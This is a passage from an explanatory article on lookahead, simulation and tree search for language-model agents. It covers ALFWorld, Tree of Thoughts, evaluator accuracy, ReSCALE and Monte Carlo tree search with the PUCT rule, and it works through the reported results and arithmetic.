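| The command only | 42 | 39 | 19% | 5% |
| The command and the game's next reply | 79 | 84 | 42% | 19% |
| The command, the reply and the newly possible commands | 116 | 117 | 77% | 81% |

The newly possible commands helped most in tasks with a hidden intermediate step, such as cooling an object before putting it away. In tasks that only required finding and placing an object, Jev solved 96% of games with the reply alone, and the extra commands did not raise that rate.

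A simple program given the same information did badly. It chose the option that shared the most words with the task, skipping any reply the game had already printed. It solved 18 games when given the fullest results, while a player choosing at random solved one. Lookahead alone was therefore not enough, because something still had to judge which results brought the goal closer. However, the word-matching rule is a weak comparison, and the study does not compare Jev with a program written for these particular tasks.

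Some of the improvement came from information that a real player would not have. Running "open cabinet 1" in the copy shows what is in the cabinet, so the player can look inside every reachable container without spending a turn. A separate test largely avoids this problem by using single decisions where the history already contains everything the player needs, but the commands that mention the task's objects are wrong. One such command is going straight to the drawer with the dirty knife. Jev's accuracy on these decisions rose from 36% to 79% with the fullest lookahead, so at least part of the gain came from better judgment of known facts.

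Whether Jev could supply the missing step depended on how the task was worded. When asked what had to happen next, it was always right if the task said "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer". If the task said "put a clean butterknife in drawer", it was right only a third of the time, and its wrong answers all skipped ahead to putting the knife away. Writing its answers to the second wording into the next call raised its accuracy from 6% to 33%, while writing in the correct next step raised it to 92%.

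Yang and colleagues tested one version of one model. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran related tests on 17 fast systems, including Jev, and on GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. They paired each choice of action with factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last command had worked. For the six most accurate systems, which include Jev and GPT-6.1, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Jev is therefore not the only system that chooses wrong actions despite answering the factual questions correctly. The share of such errors was lowest for Jev and highest for GPT-6.1, although GPT-6.1 made the fewest errors overall.

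The benefit of added text also depends on its content. In the same study, stating the next subgoal raised Jev's accuracy on ALFWorld by 16 points, while no block of facts about the current state raised it by more than 5. In states generated so that a few facts fully determined the right action, code that combined the models' own answers about those facts chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time.

### The robot test

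Yang and colleagues also tried Jev on Stacker, a simulated robot arm that has to bring a box to a marked spot. In one version, Jev set the force on each of the arm's five motors every 0.02 seconds. It never picked up a box in 20 attempts, and on average the arm's hand stayed farther from the boxes than when the forces were random.

In the other version, Jev chose among skills such as moving above a box, closing the gripper and placing the box at the target. Code worked out the joint movements for each skill and tested possible arm positions in a copy of the physics before the arm moved. Jev succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, against 8 for a controller written by hand for the task. On five new instructions, such as putting one box on top of the other, Jev succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and the unchanged controller in 3.

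This is weaker evidence for lookahead than the ALFWorld games, because the skills did much more than predict results. They replaced hundreds of tiny decisions with a few large ones and carried out the movement. The options also described what each skill was for instead of showing its simulated outcome. The new instructions do show that Jev could adapt to changed goals without new code for each one.

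The researchers could make exact copies of the ALFWorld and Stacker environments, which would not be possible for a robot in a real kitchen. The lookahead in ALFWorld took about 3 seconds per decision, compared with 0.4 seconds for the call to Jev, and went only one command deep. Finding a consequence that appears several commands later would require a deeper search.

### A damage calculator for Pokémon

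Code can help without simulating a whole turn. Fang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Neurosymbolic Reasoners*, gave a language model a calculator, a sorting tool, a route finder and a table of where household objects belong, for four kinds of text game. The model could use a tool as one of its actions, for example by choosing "mul 8 7" and reading the answer, 56. Its average performance was 88%. The model still had to decide when to use a tool and what to enter.

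Porimon (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that plays Pokémon battles, in which both players choose an action at the same time and an attack's damage depends on the two Pokémon and on chance. Each turn, a program automatically calculates the range of damage for every available attack and adds the ranges to the language model's prompt. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off, then chooses an action.

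Calculating a damage range is narrower than one-step lookahead. The range can show whether an attack is certain to knock out the opponent's current Pokémon, but not the state after the turn, which also depends on what the opponent does. PokéChamp, another Pokémon agent, searches over both players' moves.

Zhuo and colleagues compared Porimon with and without the added information in two tournaments, with 500 battles for each pair of players. In the main tournament, the estimated advantage of having the information was equivalent to winning about 51.5% of battles and was not statistically significant (p ≈ 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). In a smaller tournament among three versions of the agent, the version with the information did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004), which with 500 battles implies a win rate of roughly 58%. The researchers suggest that chance or the different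 number of comparisons may explain the disagreement, but the correction cannot explain why the estimated advantages differ in size.

Even the better result cannot be credited to the calculator alone, because the same addition also gave the model each Pokémon's special ability and the item it carried, and no version of the agent received only the damage ranges. The experiment suggests that more detailed game information helps somewhat, but does not show how much of that help comes from exact arithmetic.

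### Re-running past decisions

A program can also go back to a decision and simulate how another choice would have turned out. Before a move, the program has to average over many possible rolls because the next one is unknown. Afterwards, we usually want to know what would have happened with the luck that actually occurred.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tested how much this matters. A language model configured a mobile phone network from a written instruction, and they asked what the network would have done under a different instruction. Their method reused the random numbers used to generate the model's original wording, estimated the network's hidden conditions from what had happened, and then ran a simplified simulator under those conditions.

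With a good estimate of the original conditions, the simplified simulator predicted data speeds with an average error of 0.15. A new run of the full system with fresh randomness had an error of 0.28, even though that system was more faithful. A new run of the simplified simulator did worst, with an error of 0.33. Because both systems were simulated, the researchers could obtain the true alternative by repeating the run with the same seed, which would be impossible with a real network.

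*COUNTERMEM* uses past failures to prepare for later tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and logic puzzles. After an action fails, a language model or a set of rules proposes up to four small edits to it. The program tries each edit from a copy of the original state and scores the result from 0 to 1. Software tests, proof checkers, database results and logic solvers determine whether an edit would have worked, rather than the model.

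In one example, a database query meant to find people aged at least 18 wrongly asks for ages greater than 18. Changing ">" to "≥" gives the right result, so the program stores the correction with the condition that it applies only to requests that include the boundary. On a later task, a separately trained selector decides whether to show the model a stored correction. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the method raised scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and two kinds of agent.

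Experiments on four of the subject areas separate the effect of checking from that of storing. The table shows gains over the same agent without this memory. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also writes notes on its earlier attempts.

| Version | Gain with ReAct | Gain with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Stores corrections without checking them | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |
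| Checks edits on the current task but stores nothing | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Checks and stores | 18.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Checks and stores, but shows corrections for the wrong decisions | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |

A correction that works in one case can be wrong in the next. For example, "≥" would be wrong in a request for "strictly above 18". On tasks designed to look alike but need different answers, removing the stored conditions raised the rate of harmful use from 11.8% to 34.2%. The checks are also limited, since software tests can miss a bug.

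To test whether extra computation alone could explain the gains, the researchers had the agents generate more candidate answers without keeping any memory. This control did worse than the unaided agent in 9 of 16 comparisons, so beating it reveals little about what a well-designed use of the same computation could achieve.

*Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a method for checking an action before the agent commits to it. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 goals. A language model first lists which things in the current scene affect which others, such as a skeleton affecting the player's health. It then proposes an action. Next, the method considers three alternatives: doing nothing, doing the opposite and doing something random.

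The model writes the causal description, but a real simulator produces the results of the three alternative actions. The researchers run each alternative in a copy of the game and compare its reward r′ with the reward r for the proposed action. The proposal's score is the average of σ(r − r′) over the three alternatives, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the score is 0.5 or less, the model receives the comparison and writes a new action.

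After a million steps of training, the full method scored 20.4% on a measure that rewards success across all 22 goals. It scored 17.8% without the simulated alternatives, 16.4% without the causal description and 15.6% without either. Human experts score about 50%.

The comparison counts only the immediate reward. If walking toward a tree earns nothing until the player collects the wood, and the three alternatives also earn nothing, every term in the average is σ(0) = 0.5. The score is then 0.5, and the method prompts the model to reconsider a good step. The agent carries out the replacement without testing it in the copy.

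## Tree of Thoughts and the errors of a model that judges its own steps

In most of the systems described so far, a program computes something that the model would otherwise have to work out, such as the result of an action or the damage of an attack. Tree of Thoughts, a method by Yao and colleagues, has no such program. The language model proposes steps, works out their results and rates them, while ordinary code only keeps track of the branches and decides which to extend. Experiments with the method therefore show how much search can add without an exact simulator, and what happens when the model's ratings are wrong.

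### One puzzle, step by step

One solution to the Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each operation replaces two numbers with one, so every solution takes three operations and the search has three steps.

1. The program gives the model the numbers that remain and asks for possible next operations. The model replies with lines such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)".
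2. For each line, the model judges whether the numbers left can still make 24 and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times, and the program combines the answers into one score.
3. The program keeps the five states with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The program returns to the first instruction with each state it kept.

Three of the possible first operations lead to these states:

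| Operation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The model has to fill in the last column by judgment. It tries a few combinations and considers whether the numbers are the right size. For example, 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 are about the right size, so the model would have to try every combination to be sure they can't make 24. "Maybe" is a reasonable answer for them, but it keeps a dead state in the search.

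In the second step, both good states can lead to 4 and 6. In the third, 4 × 6 = 24 solves the puzzle, and the model writes out the whole expression.

The model's own text is the only record of the state. If the model wrote "13 − 9 = 5 (left: 4, 5, 10)", the program would copy 4, 5 and 10 into the next prompt and continue from numbers the player cannot have.

A conventional program needs no ratings because it can try every possibility. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 paths through the tree, rather than counting finished expressions. Each step allows four operations, with six pairs of numbers to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the last, which gives 24 × 12 × 4. The puzzle is useful for research because it is small enough to check, yet large enough that a model usually fails if it commits to its first idea.

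### Success rates in 2023 and now

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them. One of the methods they compared, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write intermediate steps before its answer.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
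| Up to ten tries, with the model told when an answer is wrong | 27% |
| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| Any of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states per step | 74% |

Tree of Thoughts became famous for raising the success rate from 4% to 74%, but a fairer baseline is the 49% reached by sampling a hundred chains of thought per puzzle. Those chains took about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle, compared with 5,500 for Tree of Thoughts. A puzzle also counts as solved in the 49% figure if any of its hundred chains is correct, so choosing the right answer in practice would require a way to recognize it. Around 60% of the chains had already failed after the first operation, because they began with a step such as 4 + 9 and could not go back.

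The advantage depended on the model. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles with Tree of Thoughts. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) gave the competing methods equal budgets and found that, with GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than a simple vote among many answers. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts clearly won, because the other methods soon stopped improving as the budget grew. Later models that answer without long reasoning benefited too. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o solved 9% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts.

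GPT-4 had little room to improve on tasks it could already do. A simple version of the search raised its score from 86% to 90% on grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge.

Reasoning models have since made the outer search unnecessary for this puzzle. Within one long answer, they try an operation, reject it if it fails and try another. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.0% for a single pass by Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a fairly small open-weight model. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, guided by another method, scored 99.2% on a different set of puzzles. Rahman and Mishra's much lower scores came from a deliberately hard set.

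Bhat and colleagues also ran Tree of Thoughts around the Qwen model. Across their reasoning tests, it used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single pass. In their own method, the model writes one continuous solution while code checks the intermediate results and interrupts when it finds a mistake. On the Game of 24, the method raised accuracy to 97.2% and used 62% as many tokens as the unaided model, probably because the interruptions stopped the model from pursuing useless reasoning.

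An even simpler procedure did as well when both methods allowed retries. The model wrote a whole answer, code checked it, and the model started over if the answer was wrong. With up to four attempts, this solved 99.5% of the puzzles, the same as checking along the way, but used about 50% more tokens. Ratings of half-finished attempts matter much less when a program can verify the final answer exactly.

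### Proposing steps and judging them

Tree of Thoughts can fail because the model never proposes the right operation or because it rates the resulting state too low. Yao and colleagues tested which problem was greater by using GPT-4 for one of these tasks and GPT-3.5 for the other.

| | GPT-4 judges | GPT-3.5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Replacing GPT-4 as the judge lowered the score by 10 points, while replacing it as the proposer lowered it by 43. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) similarly concluded that larger models' advantage in this method comes more from better proposals than from better judgment.

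However, the model that proposes an operation also computes the remaining numbers, so the swap changes both steps. GPT-3.5 may have proposed poor operations, or proposed good ones and got the arithmetic wrong. Using a calculator to compute each result would separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include that version.

A weak judge is also less of a problem in this puzzle when the search keeps five states at each step, because the judge only has to place one live state among the top five. When the search keeps only one state, it fails whenever the judge ranks a dead state first, and GPT-4's success rate falls to 45%. Using the judge's confidence can also help. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) extends a state only if its rating is high and the uncertainty of that rating is low, which raised the success rate from 56% to 65% in the paper's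 own experiment.

The model's errors do more damage in crosswords. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 five-by-five crosswords and used a different search, which fills in the most promising word, continues from there, and backs up when it gets stuck. After each word, the model considers every remaining clue. If it calls any clue impossible to fill, the program abandons that board and returns to the previous one.

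The search solved 4 of 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with 16% for a chain of thought. It sometimes reached a fully correct board and abandoned it because GPT-4 did not recognize a rare word. GPT-4 classified "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

When the search could not abandon boards, it reached the correct solution in 4 puzzles, including 3 that the normal version never solved within its 100 steps. It submitted only one of the 4 solutions because its rule for choosing a final board picked other boards, and its share of correct words fell to 42%. The model's judgment therefore helped on average, even though it caused the normal version to discard some correct solutions. An evaluator with a larger vocabulary would have kept them, while more search could not have recovered a board the program had already discarded.

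### RAP and LATS

Two other methods from 2023 changed where the states come from. Hao, Gu and colleagues introduced RAP in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. In RAP, the model describes the whole situation after each action instead of only adding a line to its solution. In a block-stacking task, for example, it writes where every block is after the player picks one up. Wei and colleagues explain that the same model predicts the next state and the reward, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to choose which branches to explore.

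With RAP, Meta's LLaMA-33B made successful block-stacking plans about a third more often than GPT-4 did with a chain of thought. Writing out the state evidently helped the much weaker model. But the model still has to predict that state, and if it omits a block underneath another, it will plan impossible moves.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting and Planning in Language Models*, by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, introduced LATS, which takes the states from the real environment. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the environment returns the actual result. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description, GPT-3.5 with LATS reached an average score of 75.9 out of 100, comparable to models trained specifically for the task.

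The method, like the lookahead in ALFWorld, needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A real store may not allow this once the agent has paid.

| | Computes the next state | Scores unfinished branches |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | The model | The model |
| RAP | The model | The model |
| LATS | The environment | The model |

The last column is the same for all three. LATS removes false states, but the search still depends on the model's evaluation of each branch until the branch reaches an end that the environment can grade.

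### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much the evaluator's judgment matters. They used three sets of problems: Spider and Bird, in which the model turns a question into a database query, and GSM8K, in which it writes a short Python program to solve a grade-school arithmetic problem. CodeLlama-13B wrote all the programs, so only the evaluator and the search method varied.

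The paper compares three ways of using an evaluator's scores. *Re-ranking* samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. *Iterative correction* asks the model to revise its program for up to ten rounds. *Tree search* takes the best partial program, asks the model for the next line, completes the program in several ways, and scores the completed versions. Each new line receives the highest score among its completions.

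To control the evaluator's accuracy, the researchers simulated one that had access to the right answer. It computed a true score s between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so a correct program could receive a score of 0.

When τ was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods on all three sets. Its results rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake them. Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator got better, without any such threshold. With a perfect evaluator, the three methods gave these results:

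| Problems | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider. Its GSM8K figure is also less precise than the others, because the method was so slow that the researchers ran it on 100 problems instead of 500.

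On Bird, tree search can go wrong even when its scores are perfectly accurate. Iterative correction solved 25 problems that tree search missed. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong branch from several with the same score. Early in a hard problem, every completed program fails and every branch scores 0, so the search has no basis for choosing a branch.

False high scores become more dangerous as a search considers more options. Suppose that one program out of five is correct, and that the evaluator labels each program right or wrong with 90% accuracy. If the system picks at random among the programs labeled right, or among all of them if there are none, it returns the correct one 75% of the time. With one correct program out of 20, that falls to 40%, because the evaluator now labels about two wrong programs as right on average. A larger search helps only if it finds correct programs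 faster than it finds wrong ones that the evaluator labels right.

Real evaluators in the study mostly fell short of 90%. Each one scored pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and its accuracy was how often the correct program got the higher score. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 77% on Spider, 76% on Bird and 94% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B's was 58%, 49% and 62%, which on Bird is no better than chance. These figures are roughly comparable to τ, because if scores are simply right or wrong and ties are broken at random, the simulated evaluator ranks the correct program higher with probability τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

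In half of a sample of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes on Bird, the model preferred a query that would not run. The researchers therefore ran every program, gave a score of 0 to those that crashed, and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. The table gives the share of pairs that each evaluator then judged correctly.

| Evaluator and problems | Program text only | Crashed programs score 0 | Output shown as well |
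|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, Bird | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Spider | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bird | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

The gains were large for database queries and small for arithmetic, where a wrong program usually runs without trouble and prints a plausible number.

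Even these better evaluators did not make tree search worthwhile. On Spider, the best one gave 70.3% with re-ranking and 67.5% with tree search. On Bird, it gave 23.7% with re-ranking and 21.7% with tree search. No realistic evaluator gave tree search or iterative correction a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking. Tree search was also far slower, taking 263 to 405 seconds per Bird problem, compared with 16 to 24 seconds for re-ranking.

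Chen and colleagues examined problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. On each set, at least half of tree search's failures came from the evaluator preferring a wrong program. In the rest, the search stopped before finding a correct one.

Iterative correction failed badly on GSM8K. When asked to repair its own programs, CodeLlama-13B often copied the program and added explanations in ordinary language. The added text raised the evaluator's score because it shared words with the problem, but it also stopped the program from running. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for taking the model's first answer without any search. Once crashed programs scored 0, accuracy recovered to 42.2%.

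The 90% threshold is specific to these experiments. One small model from 2023 wrote the programs, and a better model would give the evaluator fewer wrong programs to reject. The simulated evaluator also made each mistake independently, whereas a real one may misjudge the same kind of program every time.

The results seem to conflict with those from the Game of 24, where a weaker judge lowered the success rate by only 10 points. But Tree of Thoughts kept five states at each step, so a state that could still lead to a solution could be kept despite a poor rating. Chen and colleagues' search had to return the single program it rated highest. They also never changed the proposer, so their experiments cannot show whether better proposals would have helped more than better judgment.

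### Why the highest score is usually too high

An evaluator can be right on average about every option and still overestimate the one the program selects, as the Diplomacy agent did with its chosen plans. The size of this error is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose ten actions are equally good, each with a true value of v. The evaluator gives action i the score v + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so no single score is biased. The program picks the action with the highest score. That score is v plus the largest of the ten errors, which is nearly always positive.

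The largest of the ten errors is below x standard deviations only if all ten are. This happens with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x. Setting Φ(x)¹⁰ to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.933 and a median of x ≈ 1.50. The mean is slightly larger, at 1.54, because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the winning score is about 0.15 too high on average.

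The excess grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly.

| Equally good options | Average excess of the winning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

When all the options are equally good, the program loses nothing by choosing any of them, and only its forecast is wrong. When the options differ, the same errors often make it choose a worse one. If one of the ten actions is better than the others by 0.1, the program picks it only 34% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

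The excess can also make a tree search prefer the wrong branch. Suppose one opening move leads to 100 positions and another to 5, all equally good, and each move takes the highest score found below it. The first move will look about 0.13 better just because it has more positions that could get a lucky score. Chen and colleagues' tree search passed scores back in this way. Averaging the scores below a move avoids the problem, but it counts poor continuations that the player would never choose. Wei and colleagues recommend passing back the highest score when a reliable test can show whether a solution works, as in programming, and the average in noisier tasks such as mathematics.

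Scoring each option several times helps if the errors are independent. Three ratings per state, as in Tree of Thoughts, reduce a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.058 and the excess for ten options to 0.09. Scoring the winner once more gives an unbiased estimate of its value, because the new error did not affect the selection. Neither method corrects a mistake the model makes every time. If the model fails to recognize "agend" as a word, three ratings are likely to be as wrong as one.

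### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that more search can make a system worse. They started from a standard Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play. Llama 2 7B, trained further on each task, proposed the steps, and a second network scored them by predicting whether the partial solution would lead to a right answer. Their modified search, ReSCALE, kept both networks and changed only how the program allocates simulations and selects a step.

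| Task and budget | Tokens per problem | Standard search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, small | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, medium | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, large | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With the large budget on GSM8K, the standard search did no better than sampling 32 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, which reached 53.4% accuracy using about 3,500 tokens.

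The researchers examined the search trees that led to wrong answers and found that the standard search had spent most of its simulations on a few steps. This search uses a formula that favors steps with good scores and a high probability under the model, and it usually ends by taking the step it has visited most often. A step that looks good early therefore gets more visits, which make it more likely to be chosen. Running more simulations widened the gap between the favored steps and the rest.

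ReSCALE changes the choice of the next step in two ways. First, it draws a set of different candidates by *Gumbel sampling*. For every proposed step, the program takes the logarithm of its probability under the model and adds a random number g = −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. It then keeps the steps with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing steps one at a time in proportion to their probabilities, without drawing the same one twice, so likely steps are usually kept and unlikely ones sometimes are.

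*Sequential halving* then divides the simulations among the candidates in rounds. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it works like this:

| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Candidates dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The search simulates every candidate and divides each round's simulations equally among those that remain. A poor step can reach the second round through a lucky first score, but it must then score well again on new simulations. The last two candidates have seven simulations each, so visit counts cannot be used to choose between them.

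To rank the candidates, the program multiplies the estimated value of each step by at least 50 and adds the result to its first total. A difference of 0.1 in value therefore counts for at least 5 points, as much as a 150-fold difference in probability under the model. The evaluator thus largely decides which step is chosen, from candidates determined mostly by the model's preferences.

Sequential halving accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method scored 60.1%. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

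The evidence of a decline at the large budget is stronger for GSM8K than for the Game of 24. On GSM8K, the standard search lost 3.1 points between the medium and large budgets, while results at each budget typically varied by less than 1 point across groups of settings. On the Game of 24, it lost 1.4 points, and the variation was about 1 point. Ugadiarov and colleagues increased the width, depth and number of simulations together, so the table does not show which of them caused the losses.

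ReSCALE has a clear advantage only at the large budget, and the extra tokens improve its results little. On GSM8K, more than doubling the tokens added half a point. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models do far better on both tasks without any search. The comparison is still informative because both searches used the same proposer and evaluator. Equally inaccurate scores did more harm when the search gave most of its simulations to an option that scored well early.

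However, sequential halving does not correct the evaluator's errors. The network always gives the same score to the same partial solution, so further simulations help only by reaching new states below it. If the network overrates everything in a branch, that branch will win every round.

### What an exact simulator removes and what it leaves

In Tree of Thoughts, an exact simulator would take over only the calculation of the numbers left after each operation. The program could then never continue from 4, 5 and 10 after subtracting 9 from 13. In RAP, the simulator would work out the position of every block from the rules. These errors would disappear at any depth, so they could no longer compound from step to step.

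A simulator that computes one operation returns a correct state, but something still has to judge whether that state can lead to a solution, such as whether 10, 13 and 13 can still make 24. Chen and colleagues' database experiments separate computing a result from judging it. Running a query spares the evaluator from having to imagine the output. GPT-3.5-Turbo still preferred the wrong query in 10% of the pairs on Spider, because knowing the output does not settle whether it answers the question.

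The model's judgment is unnecessary only when the simulator can play every continuation to the end. A Game of 24 puzzle has 1,152 paths, so a program can try them all and check which ones give 24. This is rarely possible in chess, so the evaluator's errors remain.

The fight with two attacks, where the weak opening wins 100% of the time and the strong one 91%, shows how much those errors can matter. Suppose an exact simulator returns the correct states after one turn, and a model then estimates the chance of winning from each opening with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.14, larger than the true difference of 0.09, so the program wrongly picks the strong attack about 26% of the time.

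Reducing that to 5% would require averaging about seven independent estimates for each opening. Simulating one more turn works better, because the fight is then over and both values can be computed exactly from the rules.

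## Monte Carlo tree search guided by a language model

When a game is too long to play out every line, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only part of the game tree and searches deeper where earlier simulations went well. A language model can guide the search by suggesting which moves to simulate and by estimating the value of the positions where simulations stop.

A language model that suggests good moves often still fails to win the game, because every later move has to withstand the opponent's reply. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models without search on winning positions in xiangqi (Chinese chess). Gemini found the expected first move in 45.1% of them but went on to win only 22.1%.

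### One simulation, step by step

Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* The program adds this position and its legal moves to the tree. A language model can give each move a *prior*, a probability that reflects how promising the move looks before any simulation has tried it.
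3. *Evaluation.* The program estimates the new position's value. In the original method, it plays random moves to the end of the game and records the result. AlphaZero uses a neural network's estimate instead, and a language model can fill the same role.
4. *Backing up.* The program adds the value to the running total of every move on the path and raises each move's visit count by one. In a game for two players, a position worth 0.8 to one is worth 0.2 to the other, so the program switches between v and 1 − v from one level to the next.

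When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

Poor continuations affect a move's average less as the search goes on, because selection favors the better ones. For example, after a weak opening attack, a second weak attack is worth 1 and a strong one 0.7. If nine of ten simulations continue with the weak attack, the opening's average is 0.97, close to its true value of 1.

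### The PUCT rule

The selection score has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. AlphaZero and most of its successors use a rule called PUCT:

score = Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have taken the move.
- P is the move's prior.
- n is the number of simulations that have taken the move.
- N is the total number of visits to all the moves available in the position.
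- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets.

The second term is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a higher prior and shrinks as the search visits them more.

Suppose a language model gives the strong attack in the fight a prior of 0.7 and the weak attack a prior of 0.3. After nine simulations, the strong attack has six visits and an average value of 0.9, and the weak attack has three visits and an average value of 1.0. With c = 1.5, the strong attack scores 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 3/7 = 1.350, and the weak attack scores 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 3/4 = 1.338. The search picks the strong attack, and the new visit changes both scores.

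| Attack | Prior | Value | Visits | Score | Visits after the selection | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6 | **1.350** | 7 | 1.315 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.338 | 3 | **1.356** |

The next simulation therefore takes the weak attack, assuming that the values have not changed.

Search can take many simulations to overcome a misleading prior. If the two values stay at 0.9 and 1.0, the weak attack overtakes the strong one in visits only after about 140 simulations. A program that stops earlier and plays the most visited move will wrongly choose the strong attack, even though its value estimates favor the weak one. Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 simulations as typical for language-model agents. Playing the move with the highest average value would solve the problem here, but it can also select a move that got one lucky score.

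An older rule, UCT, has no prior. Its score is Q + C √(ln N / n), which is infinite for an untried move, so the program has to try every move once before it repeats any. PUCT can skip moves with a low prior. This saves simulations when there are many moves, but the search may never try a good move if the model gives it too low a prior. PUCT also needs a value for Q before a move's first visit. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the chess program Leela Chess Zero uses an assumed value until then.

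### DeepMind's board-game model

The most detailed test of this combination is *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), by Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to play chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

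The model has the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but it started from random weights and learned only from game data written as text. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion scored moves. The scores came from Stockfish, which measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score into a chance of winning and sorted the chances into 64 ranges. An advantage of one pawn, for example, became a chance of about 59%. Other programs scored the moves for Connect Four and Hex.

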